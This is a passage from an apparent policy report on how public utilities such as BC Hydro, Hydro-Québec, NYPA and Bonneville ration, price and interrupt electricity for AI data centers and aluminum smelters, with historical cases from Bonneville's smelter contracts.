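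Jobs per megawatt also doesn't apply to households. Homes create no jobs on site, and no utility would cut them off for that reason. The measure is useful for ranking industrial applicants and for showing what a discount costs.

### Four ways to ration

| Method | What the applicant submits | Who decides | Common ways to game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | A request for power at a site, often with a study fee | Utility staff, in date order | File early for several sites, or for more power than the project needs |
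| Auction | A price, sometimes with an offer to cut use on request | The seller, by ranking the bids | Agree with rivals to bid low, or bid high and ask for relief later |
| Published merit criteria | Evidence on jobs, investment, environment and ownership | A committee or board that awards points | Promise more than the project will deliver |
| Case-by-case choice | A proposal and whatever else officials ask for | A minister, cabinet or elected board | Lobby, or announce the project first and make refusal embarrassing |

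Real systems usually combine these methods. British Columbia scores applicants partly on a price bid, then puts the winners into an ordinary queue.

### First come, first served

A queue gives officials little discretion, so it is hard to corrupt and easy to defend in court. It works well while the utility can serve nearly everyone who asks. When requests far exceed supply, it rewards whoever filed first, even if another project is more useful or nearer to completion. In an interview, Adrian Dix, British Columbia's energy minister, called an unplanned queue "just chaos" when the utility cannot meet the demand (The Energy Mag, *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects*, 2026).

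Queues are easy to game because a place in line is valuable even to a developer who may never build. A company that has not yet chosen a site can apply to five utilities, and each will count the full load in its forecast. A land developer with no tenant can file a request, then use the place in the queue to market the site.

Utilities have responded by requiring applicants to show that their projects are real or to put money at risk. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a review of grid connection policies in 17 markets, found stronger evidence for financial commitments, such as deposits, application fees and minimum bills, than for maturity requirements, the basic conditions that an application must meet. Maturity requirements are simple and put little burden on credible developers, but there is minimal evidence that strict ones speed up connections. The review's main example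 of financial commitments is Ohio Power, whose demand pipeline fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13 after it introduced special terms for very large customers.

The Ohio figure shows that the customers behind more than half of the requested load were unwilling to commit on those terms. It does not show how much of that load was speculative, since some real projects may have moved to a state with easier terms. A shorter queue also does not prove that the remaining customers got power sooner. Still, a utility that plans for 13 gigawatts is less likely to build plants for customers who never come.

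British Columbia asks for a deposit of 25,000 Canadian dollars per megawatt, or 2.5 million for a 100 MW project. Meta's Indiana plan implies a cost of more than 10 million US dollars per megawatt, so the deposit would be less than a quarter of one percent of the cost of a similar site. That would discourage a speculator with an option on a piece of land, but a large AI company could hold places in several provinces at once and treat the lost deposits as a minor expense.

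### Auctions

A seller that must sell at cost can still use an auction if it returns the extra money. In the earlier hypothetical example, old dams produced 100 units at $30 each and buyers wanted 150. If bidding raised the price to $60, the seller would collect $3,000 more than its costs and could use that to lower household rates. The power would go to the buyers who valued it most, at least as measured by what they could pay.

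AI companies can pay far more for power than most industries. A chip that accounts for 1.5 kW of a site's load uses about 13 megawatt-hours a year, so a price rise from $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour adds about $660 a year to the cost of running it. The chip and its server cost tens of thousands of dollars. The same rise adds about $700 to the cost of making a tonne of aluminum, which sells for a few thousand. In an open auction against smelters, sawmills or food plants, AI sites would win nearly every time. Economists would generally call that efficient, but Ross would have objected because the auction could move power from industries with many workers to one with few.

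Companies can rig an auction by agreeing to keep their bids low, which is easier when only a few of them want the power. A company can also overbid to win and then ask for better terms once local jobs and tax revenue depend on the site. A deposit helps if the winner walks away, but does little to stop it from renegotiating.

Few sellers have made price the deciding factor. BloombergNEF found that competitive processes are emerging where grid capacity is scarce, but their priorities differ. Singapore requires data centers to meet national strategic objectives, Spain ranks applications by sustainability, and German grid operators give more weight to a project's maturity and technical readiness. None of the three considers price, but the state-owned power company EDF does in its tender for sites in France.

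### British Columbia's scored competition

British Columbia's provincially owned utility, BC Hydro, has one of the most detailed public systems for choosing among AI sites. The Government of British Columbia (2026) announced it on January 30, 2026, under a 2025 law. Data center projects of 10 MW or more must compete for power, while mining, forestry, gas and manufacturing projects stay in the normal queue. The *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* describes the aim as supporting industry while "pacing growth for certain emerging sectors."

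BC Hydro's request for applications (2026) makes up to 400 MW available in a first round covering two years, with 300 MW for AI data centers and 100 MW for conventional ones. Conventional and AI projects compete separately, and any power that conventional projects leave unused goes to AI. Each project may request at most 145 MW. The entire AI allocation would supply less than a third of Meta's Indiana campus.

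Applicants first had to meet three minimum conditions:

- a promise to pay at least 10 percent above the standard rate
- evidence that the company or an affiliate could finance the project
- a commitment to cut at least a tenth of the project's demand on 24 hours' notice, without payment, for at least 144 hours a year

BC Hydro then studied what it would cost to connect each project that passed. After seeing the results, an applicant could change its price and offer deeper cuts. BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) confirms that both would earn more points. BC Hydro scores the final applications out of 100.

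| Criterion | Points | Examples of what counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost and benefit to BC Hydro | 30 | Price offered, cost of service, willingness to cut use |
| Data sovereignty | 30 | Where the applicant is incorporated, degree of foreign control and access |
| Community and provincial economy | 20 | Jobs, training, reuse of old industrial land, location in a declining region |
| Environment | 10 | Efficient use of power and water, readiness to reuse heat |
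| First Nations benefits and impacts | 10 | Ownership stakes, jobs, contracts, letters of support |

Jobs are only one part of a 20-point category, so Ross's test counts for little here. Control over data counts for much more. Suppose a foreign company offers a very high price and earns all 30 cost points, but gets only 5 for data sovereignty. A Canadian company offers the minimum price and earns 15 points for cost and 27 for data sovereignty. If the two score equally on everything else, the Canadian company wins by seven points, and the foreign company could not close the gap by bidding more. No part of the score depends on how safely the applicant develops its AI systems.

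BC Hydro gives each applicant all the power it requested or none. If the two highest-ranked AI projects each asked for 145 MW, they would use 290 of the 300 MW, and a third project that asked for 50 MW would not be offered the remaining 10 MW. An applicant that asked for less might therefore get power ahead of a better project that asked for more. Applicants cannot plan for this because they do not know how much their rivals requested.

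BC Hydro appoints the committee that awards the points. The rules forbid applicants to lobby the utility or the provincial government about the result, or to discuss their bids with one another, and a lawyer acts as independent fairness monitor. These protections are useful, but the rules also let BC Hydro reduce the allocation, cancel the process or reject any application. Unless the rules state otherwise, BC Hydro does not have to act reasonably or give reasons when it makes a discretionary decision. It may publish aggregate results but will keep individual bids private, so outsiders could learn who won but would struggle to check the reasons.

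The questions companies sent to BC Hydro show that they were looking for ways around the competition. One question was whether a company could also apply for less than 9.9 MW through the normal route. BC Hydro allowed this for separate projects, such as those on different sites, but required phases of one project to be counted together. It also counts all growth after February 1, 2026, rather than growth in any one year, so a company can't stay under the limit by growing slowly, as it can under Bonneville's large-load rule.

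Others asked whether they could buy an existing factory with 50 MW of service and turn it into a data center. BC Hydro said such a site would have to compete like any other. Another asked about a building that would hold both a data center and a vertical farm. Only the data center's share has to compete, and the applicant works out the split, which leaves some room to understate that share. Applicants also declare whether a project is for AI or conventional computing, so a company planning both in one building has a reason to choose the pool with weaker rivals.

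The queue still influenced who had to compete. Data center projects that had signed an agreement for a detailed connection study by February 1 were exempt, while others already in line had to compete or lose their place. One questioner asked whether BC Hydro would treat Bell Canada and Telus separately, since they had announced projects totaling well over 400 MW. BC Hydro declined to discuss particular projects. Applicants had about five weeks to prepare, and BC Hydro refused requests for 60 or 90 more days, which favored companies that already had land, financing and a plan.

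The B.C. Conservative Party, in opposition, accused the government of "rationing" power and picking "winners and losers," the radio station CJME reported. The party argued that the real problem is a shortage of generation and transmission. The party is right that a competition adds no power, but new dams and lines take years to build, and the province needs some rule for allocating power until then. A queue also favors some applicants over others, based on when they applied.

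BC Hydro planned to tell applicants the outcome in mid-September 2026, according to its *Emerging industries connections*. A winner gets only the right to enter or stay in the connection queue, and must then go through the usual studies. BC Hydro estimated each project's connection cost as if none of the others existed, so two winners that need the same substation may both face higher costs than they bid on. A winner forfeits its deposit if it drops out or is not taking power by the end of 2034. It will therefore be years before anyone can judge whether the scoring picked good projects. BC Hydro expects another round in early 2028.

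### Scoring jobs in Quebec and New York

Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, applied Ross's test more directly in 2019, when it offered 300 MW to cryptocurrency companies and scored them on jobs, payroll and investment per megawatt, with further points for reusing heat. Cryptocurrency sites are warehouses of computers with very few staff, much like AI sites. By late 2022 about 270 MW remained unallocated, and Hydro-Québec asked its regulator for permission to use the power for other customers. Falling cryptocurrency prices probably explain part of this, but demanding criteria can also leave power unsold. That did Quebec little harm because other buyers were waiting, but it would have been expensive in the Northwest of 1939.

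The New York Power Authority, a state agency that owns large dams at Niagara Falls and on the St. Lawrence River, has used job and investment criteria for much longer. Its Recharge New York program offers 910 MW to businesses and nonprofits. Half comes from the dams, and the authority buys the other half on the market. Applicants state how many jobs they will keep or create, how much they will invest, how significant electricity is to their costs, and whether they might close or leave the state without the power. A state board recommends which applications to accept, and the authority's trustees award power for up to seven years.

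New York's main advantage is that it can check hiring after it allocates power. Its contracts include job commitments, and the authority can reduce a company's power if employment falls well short. British Columbia's deposit gives it less leverage over jobs, because BC Hydro returns the money 30 business days after it starts supplying power, before anyone can count the permanent staff.

The New York criteria favor a company that can show it might leave, but only the company knows whether the threat is real, so an employer that never intended to move can still get a discount for staying. Counting the jobs at firms that receive power does not show how many the discount saved, because the count includes jobs that would have stayed anyway.

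### Choice by ministers

Quebec has also given the choice to a politician. Since 2023, connections of 5 MW or more have needed approval from the provincial energy minister, who considers the grid's capacity and the project's economic, social and environmental effects. Before that, Hydro-Québec generally had to serve requests of up to 50 MW. Applicants submit their projects to the utility and the government, but no fixed score guarantees approval.

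In November 2023, in its first big round of awards, the Quebec government gave 956 MW to eleven industrial projects. The largest share, 354 MW or more than a third of the total, went to a battery factory that the Swedish company Northvolt planned near Montreal. The project failed after Northvolt's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025 and Quebec ended its support for the factory that September.

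A scoring committee could have made the same mistake, since Northvolt offered thousands of jobs and had backing from large carmakers and several governments. But the government had also put public money into the factory, which gave ministers a reason to favor it unrelated to the best use of electricity. Choosing case by case lets a government respond to things that a formula misses, such as a war or the collapse of a region's main employer. But it also favors the applicant with the best political contacts, and a rejected company may never learn what it should have done differently.

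Other Canadian provinces are moving toward more control over these decisions. *Four provinces set different rules for data centres* (Friesen, August 2026) describes the different approaches of Ontario, Alberta, Quebec and British Columbia to grid access, power costs and local approval. New Brunswick followed in November. *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the province will apply the test to both new projects and those already under review, and plans legislation to give itself more control over electricity deals. Applying a new test to pending projects lets a government catch bad deals before anyone signs them. It also encourages developers to sign as early as possible, as the study agreements in British Columbia did.

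## How the price is set

British Columbia required applicants to promise to pay at least 10 percent more than the standard rate. Most public sellers instead set prices by formula, using four main methods, alone or in combination.

Under average-cost pricing, the seller adds up a year's costs, including debt payments on its dams and lines, and divides them by the power it expects to sell. Federal law steers Bonneville towards this method. Bonneville must recover its costs and repay the Treasury, but also aim for the "lowest possible rates to consumers consistent with sound business principles" (Federal Register notice, 1986). This pricing gave the Northwest a large early advantage. In 1940, private power companies in smelter towns elsewhere charged industry at least double Bonneville's rates, according to Barringer's *Changing Currents*.

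A seller can instead charge a new customer the cost of new supply, usually the price of an extra plant or purchase contract. Existing customers then pay no more than before, and the new customer gets no share of the cheap power from old dams.

Market pricing means charging what other buyers would pay. In the Northwest, the usual reference price is the one at the Mid-Columbia hub, where utilities and traders buy and sell power by the day and the hour. The seller loses nothing by choosing one customer over another, but its income varies with the weather and the price of gas. Market prices can also fall below average cost, as they did in the mid-1990s. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Industrials Force BPA Discount* reported in December 1995 that seven of Bonneville's industrial customers had won cheaper five-year contracts. They could leave if Bonneville failed to cut its rate to $22.60 per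 megawatt-hour.

The fourth method links the price of power to the price of the customer's product. A smelter pays less for power when aluminum is cheap and more when it is expensive. Quebec's smelters often buy power on these terms, according to Gallucci's *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power*.

### Bonneville's rates from 2025 to 2028

The Bonneville Power Administration's *Current Power Rates* gives average prices for the three years from October 2025. The Tier 2 prices below come from the agency's *2026 Power Rate Schedules and General Rate Schedule Provisions* (2025). Transmission costs extra in every case.

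| Customer | Price per megawatt-hour | Main basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public utility, Tier 1 | $37.77 | Average cost of the existing system |
| Public utility, Tier 2 | $67.40 to $70.66, depending on the year | Market price plus a charge |
| Direct industry | $45.60 | Average cost plus a surcharge |
| New large single load | $111.27 | Cost of new supply |

The direct-industry rate is the Tier 1 rate plus a $7.98 surcharge that helps pay for the residential exchange. Port Townsend Paper, the last customer on this rate, has a contract for 15.75 MW.

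A utility that buys at Tier 2 could choose the fixed price in the table or the daily Mid-Columbia price plus about $17. The two options cost the same if the Mid-Columbia price averages about $54 in the first year and $50 to $51 in the next two. This suggests Bonneville expected market prices near those levels. At those prices, Tier 1 power costs $13 to $16 less than the market price, and power for a new large load costs about twice the market price.

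For the 100 aMW site in the earlier example, power at the new-load rate costs about $64 million a year more than at the Tier 1 rate, so a utility has good reason to look for other supplies first. According to the Bonneville Power Administration's *Power costs and revenue* (2025), new large loads bring in half a cent of each dollar of power revenue, compared with 9 cents from Tier 2 and 12 cents from surplus power sold at negotiated prices. So far, the rate has done more to keep large loads away from Bonneville's supply than to raise money.

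These averages can change within the three years because Bonneville has no shareholders and has to recover the cost of bad years from its customers. Three years of below-average water and expensive purchases left its power business with less cash than its 60-day minimum. The Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Even With Below-Average Water Year Bonneville Power Hits Financial Targets* reported a planned surcharge of about 2.2 percent on most Tier 1 power for the year to September 2026.

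### A power price that followed aluminum

In the early 1980s, after several steep increases in Bonneville's rates, the Northwest smelters cut production or shut down whenever aluminum was cheap. Bonneville had surplus power and could not predict how much the smelters, its largest industrial customers, would buy. In August 1986 it introduced a variable rate tied to the market price of aluminum three months earlier. Smelters could keep the standard industrial rate, but all of them signed ten-year contracts for the variable one.

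The formula for the first year had a flat middle section and a slope on either side.

| Aluminum price, cents per pound | Power price per megawatt-hour | Power cost per tonne of aluminum, at 14.5 MWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53.2 or less | $15.00 (floor) | $218 |
| 53.2 to 61 | $22.80, less $1 for each cent below 61 | $218 to $331 |
| 61 to 72 | $22.80 (the standard rate) | $331 |
| 72 to 80 | $22.80, plus $0.75 for each cent above 72 | $331 to $418 |
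| 80 or more | $28.80 (ceiling) | $418 |

On the lower slope, each one-cent-per-pound drop in the aluminum price cut a smelter's revenue by about $22 per tonne and its power bill by $14.50 per tonne, so the lower rate offset about two-thirds of the loss. On the upper slope, Bonneville took about half of each extra cent. Outside the two slopes, the smelter bore the full effect of any price change. Compared with the standard rate, a 300 aMW smelter paid $20.5 million a year less at the floor and $15.8 million more at the ceiling.

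The floor rose by $1 every second year, averaging $17 over the ten years. Each July, Bonneville raised or lowered the aluminum prices at which the slopes began, to follow production costs. It used national cost indexes because an index of the smelters' own costs would have taken away part of what a plant gained by becoming more efficient. From the sixth year, the upper slope would start at a point based on the average aluminum price since the rate began.

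Bonneville had studied a version that protected its revenue better, with a higher floor and smaller discounts, but concluded that smelters probably would not choose it. Because the rate was voluntary, its terms had to appeal to both sides. Bonneville kept the right to end the rate after five years.

### Who gained and who paid

Aluminum prices recovered in 1987, within a year of the rate's start. The Bonneville Power Administration's *Administrator's Final Record of Decision* (1991), which extended the rate to 1996, estimated that the rate would bring in $230 million more over its first five years than the standard rate. In the 52 months to November 1990, the power price was at or above the standard rate for 38 months and at the ceiling for 23 of those.

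The timing was lucky, and neither side expected Bonneville to gain much more. The smelters forecast that Bonneville would gain at least $249 million over the full ten years, so on these estimates most of the gain had already arrived. Bonneville forecast that in the last three years the smelters would pay $19.6 million more under the variable rate, mainly because they would run more. But it expected to end up $19.2 million worse off overall, because it would have to buy more power and would have less surplus to sell. Bonneville regarded that as close to neutral and kept the rate because it made demand steadier.

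The forecast had changed because the surplus was nearly gone. In 1986 a discount to a smelter cost other customers little because Bonneville had few better uses for the power. By 1991 it could use the same power to avoid expensive purchases. A seller that is short of power today would lose much more by offering a low minimum price.

Aluminum prices later slumped, and other customers had to help cover the loss. In the House Committee on Natural Resources' *BPA Proposed Fiscal Year 1994 Budget* (1993), Randall Hardy, then Bonneville's administrator, testified that a rate increase had grown from under 12 percent to as much as 25 percent in three months. Drought accounted for about 8 of the extra percentage points, and the fall in aluminum prices for 2 or 3. Hardy equated one point with $25 million, so the aluminum part came to $50 million to $75 million.

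The rate may still have been a good deal for the other customers, since a closed smelter would have paid nothing towards Bonneville's fixed costs. Bonneville had expected the aluminum industry to employ over 900 more people on average with the rate than without it. It had also hoped that a closed smelter at The Dalles, Oregon, would reopen. The plant did reopen, and a congressman told the 1993 hearing that it employed 489 people. Higher aluminum prices would also have helped the plant, so its reopening can't be attributed to the rate alone.

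Bonneville proposed a second variable rate for 2002 to 2006. *Service Proposal for Direct Service Industrial Customers*, rate case testimony by Berwager, Oliver and Clark, describes a power price of $23.50 when aluminum sold for 68 cents a pound. The power price would fall to a floor of $19 if aluminum dropped by 6 cents and rise to a ceiling of $28.50 if aluminum gained 6 cents. Berwager, Oliver and Clark expected the average to match a fixed price of $23.50.

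Bonneville would have to buy 450 aMW to serve the smelters, and the witnesses thought its purchase costs would probably stay close to the forecast. The West Coast power shortage of 2000 and 2001 proved them wrong. A formula based on the price of aluminum gave Bonneville no protection, because it did not respond to the cost of power.

### What $10 per megawatt-hour means to each industry

A smelter that uses 14.5 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminum pays $145 more per tonne when the price of power rises by $10 per megawatt-hour. At 68 cents a pound, a tonne sold for about $1,500, so the rise would take almost a tenth of the revenue. The smelter cannot pass the cost on, since buyers around the world pay much the same price for aluminum. Berwager and colleagues put power at 30 percent of a smelter's operating costs, the largest single item.

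They also estimated how much of the Northwest's smelter demand would be at risk of shutdown at different power prices. In the cases below, market power costs $28 per megawatt-hour before transmission, and the smelters either buy all their power at that price or get half of it from Bonneville at $25.

| Aluminum price, cents per pound | Smelter demand at risk, all power at $28 | Smelter demand at risk, half at $25 |
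| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 84% | 74% |
| 68 | 68% | 36% |
| 70 | 36% | 20% |

Buying half the power at $25 lowers the average price by only $1.50, or about $22 per tonne, but with aluminum at 68 cents, that cut the share of demand at risk almost in half. The effect was strongest in a narrow range of aluminum prices. With aluminum at 60 cents, 84 percent of the demand remained at risk even if Bonneville supplied half the power at $18. Bonneville was arguing for its own offer to the smelters, and these results came from a model, but they fit the industry's thin margins, since a few dollars either way decided whether many plants ran.

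A one-gigawatt AI site running at 80 percent of capacity uses about 7 million megawatt-hours a year, so a $10 rise in the price per megawatt-hour adds about $70 million to its annual power bill. That is small compared with the cost of the site. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI site at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. The smelter in the next table is one that Emirates Global Aluminium, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, plans to build in Oklahoma. Gallucci puts its cost at $4 billion and its output at about 600,000 tonnes a year.

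| | Planned Oklahoma smelter | One-gigawatt AI site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to build | $4 billion | $50 billion to $60 billion |
| Electricity per year | 8.7 million MWh | 7.0 million MWh |
| Yearly cost of a $10 rise | $87 million | $70 million |
| That cost as a share of the building cost | 2.2% | 0.12% to 0.14% |

The same rise costs the smelter at least fifteen times as much per dollar invested. An economist at the Northwest Power and Conservation Council made the same comparison when speaking to Barringer and added that profit margins in aluminum were also low.

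Delay costs an AI company far more than expensive power does. If the company writes off $35 billion of chips over five years, the chips lose $7 billion in value a year. Leaving them idle for three weeks would cost more than paying an extra $50 per megawatt-hour for a whole year. A careful company would wait to buy the chips until it had power, but its next model would then fall behind its competitors'. Getting power soon is therefore worth more to the company than a discount, which gives an advantage to a public seller that can supply it.

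The price of electricity matters more as a site gets older. Once the company has written off the chips, electricity is one of the main costs of running them, and a high rate could lead the company to switch them off earlier. A contract that suits both sides in the second year may look expensive to the company by the eighth.

### Smelters and data centers bidding for the same power

Aluminum companies say they cannot match what technology companies pay. In December 2025, Alcoa's chief financial officer, Molly Beerman, said the company looked for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour while data centers were paying more than $100 (S&P Global, 2026). Gallucci reports a similar gap. The Aluminum Association, the industry's trade group, estimated that a new US smelter would need a 20-year contract at $40 or less, while contracts with new renewable plants cost $50 to $60. Technology companies had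 signaled they would pay over $100 for nuclear and gas power. Home (2025), a metals columnist, described them as "willing to pay almost anything."

Some of this evidence comes from an industry that wants cheaper power and public support. Prices of $100 also tend to involve specific plants and long commitments, so they do not show what a technology company would pay for ordinary power. AI also does not explain why most American smelters closed. The country had 33 smelters in 1980, 25 in 2000 and four now, and most of that decline came before the AI boom. Beerman saw no direct competition for the power that Alcoa's existing smelters use, but she expected new smelters to face it.

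The two planned smelters fit her view. Century Aluminum, a US producer, announced a new plant in March 2024, and Emirates Global Aluminium announced the Oklahoma plant in May 2025. S&P Global reported in January 2026 that neither had a final power contract. Reporters have not identified a block of power that either company lost to a data center, so competition is a plausible but unproven contributor to the delay.

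Tariffs complicate the comparison. In early January 2026, US buyers paid almost 97 cents a pound on top of the world aluminum price, nearly four times the premium of a year earlier. The increase, about $1,600 a tonne, would on paper cover a rise of $110 per megawatt-hour in the price of power. Beerman was still asking for power at $30 to $40. A company planning a smelter for several decades cannot count on a tariff that a later president may remove.

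Bonneville's current prices would not solve the smelters' problem either. Its direct-industry rate of $45.60 already exceeds the $40 limit before transmission. Only Tier 1 power would be cheap enough, but a new smelter could not get it because the large-load rule applies to smelters as well as data centers.

### Should AI sites pay more than cost?

The price for a new AI site could be based on the average cost of the dams or on the much higher cost of the power that the seller has to add. Few people who worry about household bills would give an AI company the lower price. It is harder to decide whether a public seller should charge more than the full cost of new supply.

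The case for charging AI companies a premium starts with their ability to pay. A seller that charged a one-gigawatt site the Tier 1 price when the company would have paid $100 per megawatt-hour would give up about $436 million a year. For a campus like Meta's in Indiana, with 300 permanent jobs, that is almost $1.5 million per job each year. A discount could keep a smelter open, whereas most of a discount to an AI company would probably go to its owners. The seller could use a premium to lower household rates or build new supply, and a high price would discourage companies that only wanted to hold a place in the queue. Bonneville already applies this reasoning when it sells surplus power at negotiated prices.

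One objection to charging AI companies a premium is that Congress created Bonneville to sell power at the lowest price that covers its costs. A seller that charges each customer as much as that customer can bear is acting like a private monopoly. Many states also bar utilities from charging similar customers different prices without a good reason, and an AI site may use power in the same way as an ordinary data center next door. If the public wants a share of AI profits, a tax can reach every AI company, including those that buy from private utilities or build their own gas plants, while a premium reaches only the companies that choose public power and may send them elsewhere.

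The smelter contracts also show the danger of relying on premium payments. Aluminum companies paid extra in the good years of the late 1980s, but Bonneville's other customers faced higher rates when aluminum prices slumped. A utility that uses a premium from an AI company to hold down household bills would have to raise them if the company left or negotiated a lower price. Its board might also become reluctant to refuse the company's requests.

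Linking the power price to AI revenue, as Bonneville did with aluminum, would carry the same risk with less reason to take it. AI services have no single world price, though the rental price of AI chips comes close. The seller would share in an AI company's profits and losses, but a discount on power during a slump would do little to save a company whose main cost was chips.

There is a strong case for charging the full cost of new supply, which should include the seller's risk of building for a customer that may leave. A premium above that cost is easier to defend if the seller treats it as temporary income and uses it to pay off debt or build reserves, so that household rates don't depend on it.

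## Who controls the power in a shortage

In a shortage, power that a customer bought at $25 per megawatt-hour may be worth $250 to someone else. Price formulas are written for ordinary years, so the contract must also specify who can redirect the power and who collects the difference. Bonneville and the smelters handled this in three ways, sometimes within months of each other.

| Arrangement | Who redirects the power | Who gains |
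| --- | --- | --- |
| Interruption | The seller, under conditions in the contract | The customer pays less in every year, and the seller gets the power when it needs it |
| Buyback | Both, by agreement during the shortage | Each gets what it can bargain for |
| Resale | The customer | The customer keeps the market price, less what it paid and anything it agrees to share |

A smelter can make a large profit by reselling even a modest block of power. If it stops using 100 MW for 30 days, it frees 72,000 megawatt-hours. If it bought that power at $25 per megawatt-hour and sells it at $250, it makes $16.2 million before selling costs and the wages of idle workers.

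### The quarter that Bonneville could cut

Under the 1981 contracts, the Bonneville Power Administration could interrupt a quarter of each smelter's supply to protect deliveries to its firm customers. Bonneville explained in its 1995 *Administrator's Record of Decision*, which approved the next contracts, that such rights let it cut power to a few very large plants if a major line or generator failed, and so avoid a blackout for many other customers. The alternative was to keep generators idle and ready. A running smelter cost nothing to keep ready, though Bonneville paid for the right to interrupt it through a credit on the smelter's rate.

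*The West Coast Energy Crisis* (Hanners, 2020), part of a history of the Columbia Falls smelter in Montana, describes an early interruption of industrial power. During a very cold spell in the winter of 1968–69, when the Hanford nuclear plant was also out of service, Bonneville imported 700 MW and cut as much as 400 MW of interruptible industrial load at peak times.

The smelters were also useful on ordinary days. They used as much power at night as in the daytime, so their share of Bonneville's load might rise from 30 percent by day to more than half at night. Utilities in the Southwest took power from Bonneville at peak hours and returned cheaper energy at night. The smelters used that energy while Bonneville kept water behind the dams for the next day.

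How much power a smelter can give up depends on how long the seller needs it. A pot can go without current for only about an hour, but a smelter can reduce its load for longer by shutting off groups of pots in turn. On June 28, 2000, the Columbia Falls smelter shut off its five potlines, the long rows of pots that share one current, one after another for an hour each, starting at 3 p.m. Workers warmed the pots beforehand. The plant used 345 MW at full output, so this freed about 69 MW for five hours.

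To free power for a month, a smelter has to drain its pots and close the line. The right to interrupt its power therefore protected well against a failed generator but much less well against a dry year.

### Leaving for the market in 1995 and 1996

In the mid-1990s power was cheap because gas prices had fallen, the West Coast had surplus power plants, and some marketers seemed willing to work for little or no profit to get into the region. Bonneville was charging its industrial customers an average of $25.90 per megawatt-hour. The smelters wanted to buy less from Bonneville, and their contracts allowed them to leave on a year's notice. Bonneville's 1995 decision lists deals that its rivals had already made.

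| Smelter owner | Power | Supplier | Price per megawatt-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northwest Aluminum | 70 MW | Washington Water Power | $25.50, August to February only |
| Kaiser | Up to 50 MW | Washington Water Power | Undisclosed |
| Alcoa, through Chelan County's public utility district | 50 aMW | Enron | $19.00 |
| Columbia Falls | 245 aMW | PacifiCorp (145) and Enron (100) | Not given |

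Northwest Aluminum planned to buy on the spot market for the rest of the year, and expected to pay $19 to $21 on average.

In a rate settlement in March 1995, Bonneville had already agreed that the smelters could eventually buy all of the interruptible quarter of their power from other suppliers. In September it offered them five-year contracts at $22.60, with deliveries starting in October 1996. Hanners reports that industrial customers had signed for 2,100 MW by early November, and that Bonneville's share of the smelters' power fell from nearly all to about 60 percent.

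The new contracts were take-or-pay, so a company owed for its full block of power whether or not it made any aluminum. Bonneville had shared the cost of a slump under the earlier rate, which was linked to the aluminum price, but now the companies carried all of it. In return, each company could choose once, by February 1, 1996, what would happen to power it could not use. It could pay a fixed fee, which Hanners gives as $5 per megawatt-hour, to be excused from taking the power, or it could have Bonneville resell the power and credit the company with the proceeds, less Bonneville's costs.

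Bonneville assumed it could sell surplus power for about $17 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a smelter that resold 100 MW for 30 days would have lost about $400,000, so the resale option looked useful only for limiting losses when the aluminum market was bad. Bonneville was more worried about losing its customers. It estimated that signing contracts for 1,200 average megawatts would leave it $89 million a year better off than signing none.

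The contracts also shrank the emergency reserve, because Bonneville could restrict only the power it delivered under them. Bonneville had less control over the smelters' load than before, and several of the companies had more control over what happened to the power.

### Smelters that earned more by stopping

In 1996 the companies that bought power on the market paid $16 or $17 per megawatt-hour. In June 2000 the average wholesale price in the Northwest was $180, compared with an average of $16 for the previous three Junes. Vanalco, which owned the Vancouver smelter and depended heavily on the market, cut production by 80 percent and laid off 450 workers.

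A smelter that had bought power in advance at a fixed price, and had the right to resell it, earned more by shutting down and selling the power once the market price exceeded the value of the metal that power could produce. With aluminum at about $1,500 a tonne, each megawatt-hour produced about $103 worth of metal, before the cost of alumina, carbon and labor.

Kaiser was the best-known case. In June 2000 it began to close potlines at its Tacoma and Mead smelters in Washington, affecting about 400 hourly workers. *Kaiser's Decision to Temporarily Shut Down Smelters Affects Aluminum Prices* (2000) reported that Kaiser had also sold 100 MW of power it had under contract until June 2001. The power came from suppliers other than Bonneville, so the sale drew less criticism than Kaiser's later sales of Bonneville power.

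In December Kaiser shut the rest of Mead and sold 191 MW of its Bonneville power for the remainder of the month at $500 per megawatt-hour. It had bought the power for about $22.50 and made $52 million. Torvik (2000), in *Kaiser makes a bundle by reselling power*, reported that during the same cold spell Bonneville and Seattle City Light, the city's utility, began drawing down reservoir water they had been saving to help carry young salmon to the sea in spring.

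Kaiser Aluminum's *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report to US securities regulators, lists $207.8 million in power sales for 2000, which left a net gain of $159.5 million after employee costs and other expenses. In early 2001 the company agreed to further sales that would add about $260 million before some of the costs. Kaiser's income before tax for 2000 was $25.4 million, so without the power sales it would have reported a large loss.

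### What each company agreed to

Kaiser, Columbia Falls and Golden Northwest, which owned the smelters at Goldendale and The Dalles, had the right to resell their power. McCook Metals, which took over the Longview smelter in February 2001, and the Alcoa-led owners of the Ferndale smelter did not, so they had to negotiate a buyback with Bonneville. The table draws on Hanners, except for Kaiser's sums, which come from its annual report.

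| Owner | Resale right | Proceeds | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaiser | Yes | $207.8 million in 2000 and about $260 million agreed in early 2001 | Full wages from November to January, then 70 percent, with medical benefits |
| Golden Northwest | Yes | About $400 million | 20 to 25 percent to Bonneville, $100 million towards a gas-fired power plant, some pay for laid-off workers |
| Columbia Falls | Yes | Perhaps $75 million expected from 100 MW | A share to Bonneville, six or eight months' pay, health insurance through 2001 |
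| McCook Metals, Longview | No | $226 million | No claim on federal power after 2006, once its planned gas plant was running |
| Alcoa and partners, Ferndale | No | $50 million to $70 million a year for two years | Wages, salaries and benefits for 930 workers, with another $1.75 million a year for local taxes |

The $226 million McCook received at Longview was probably all or mostly Bonneville's buyback payment. Hanners describes it as money from reselling 420 MW, but also writes that McCook had no resale clause and that Bonneville would pay it less than half the market price. Either way, McCook received more for not using the power than the $140 million it had just paid for the smelter.

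The gains look very different when each is put on the same footing, as the return on 100 MW for 30 days.

| Case | Contract price per megawatt-hour | Price received | Gain on 72,000 megawatt-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resale as Bonneville forecast it in 1995 | $22.60 | $17 | Loss of $0.4 million |
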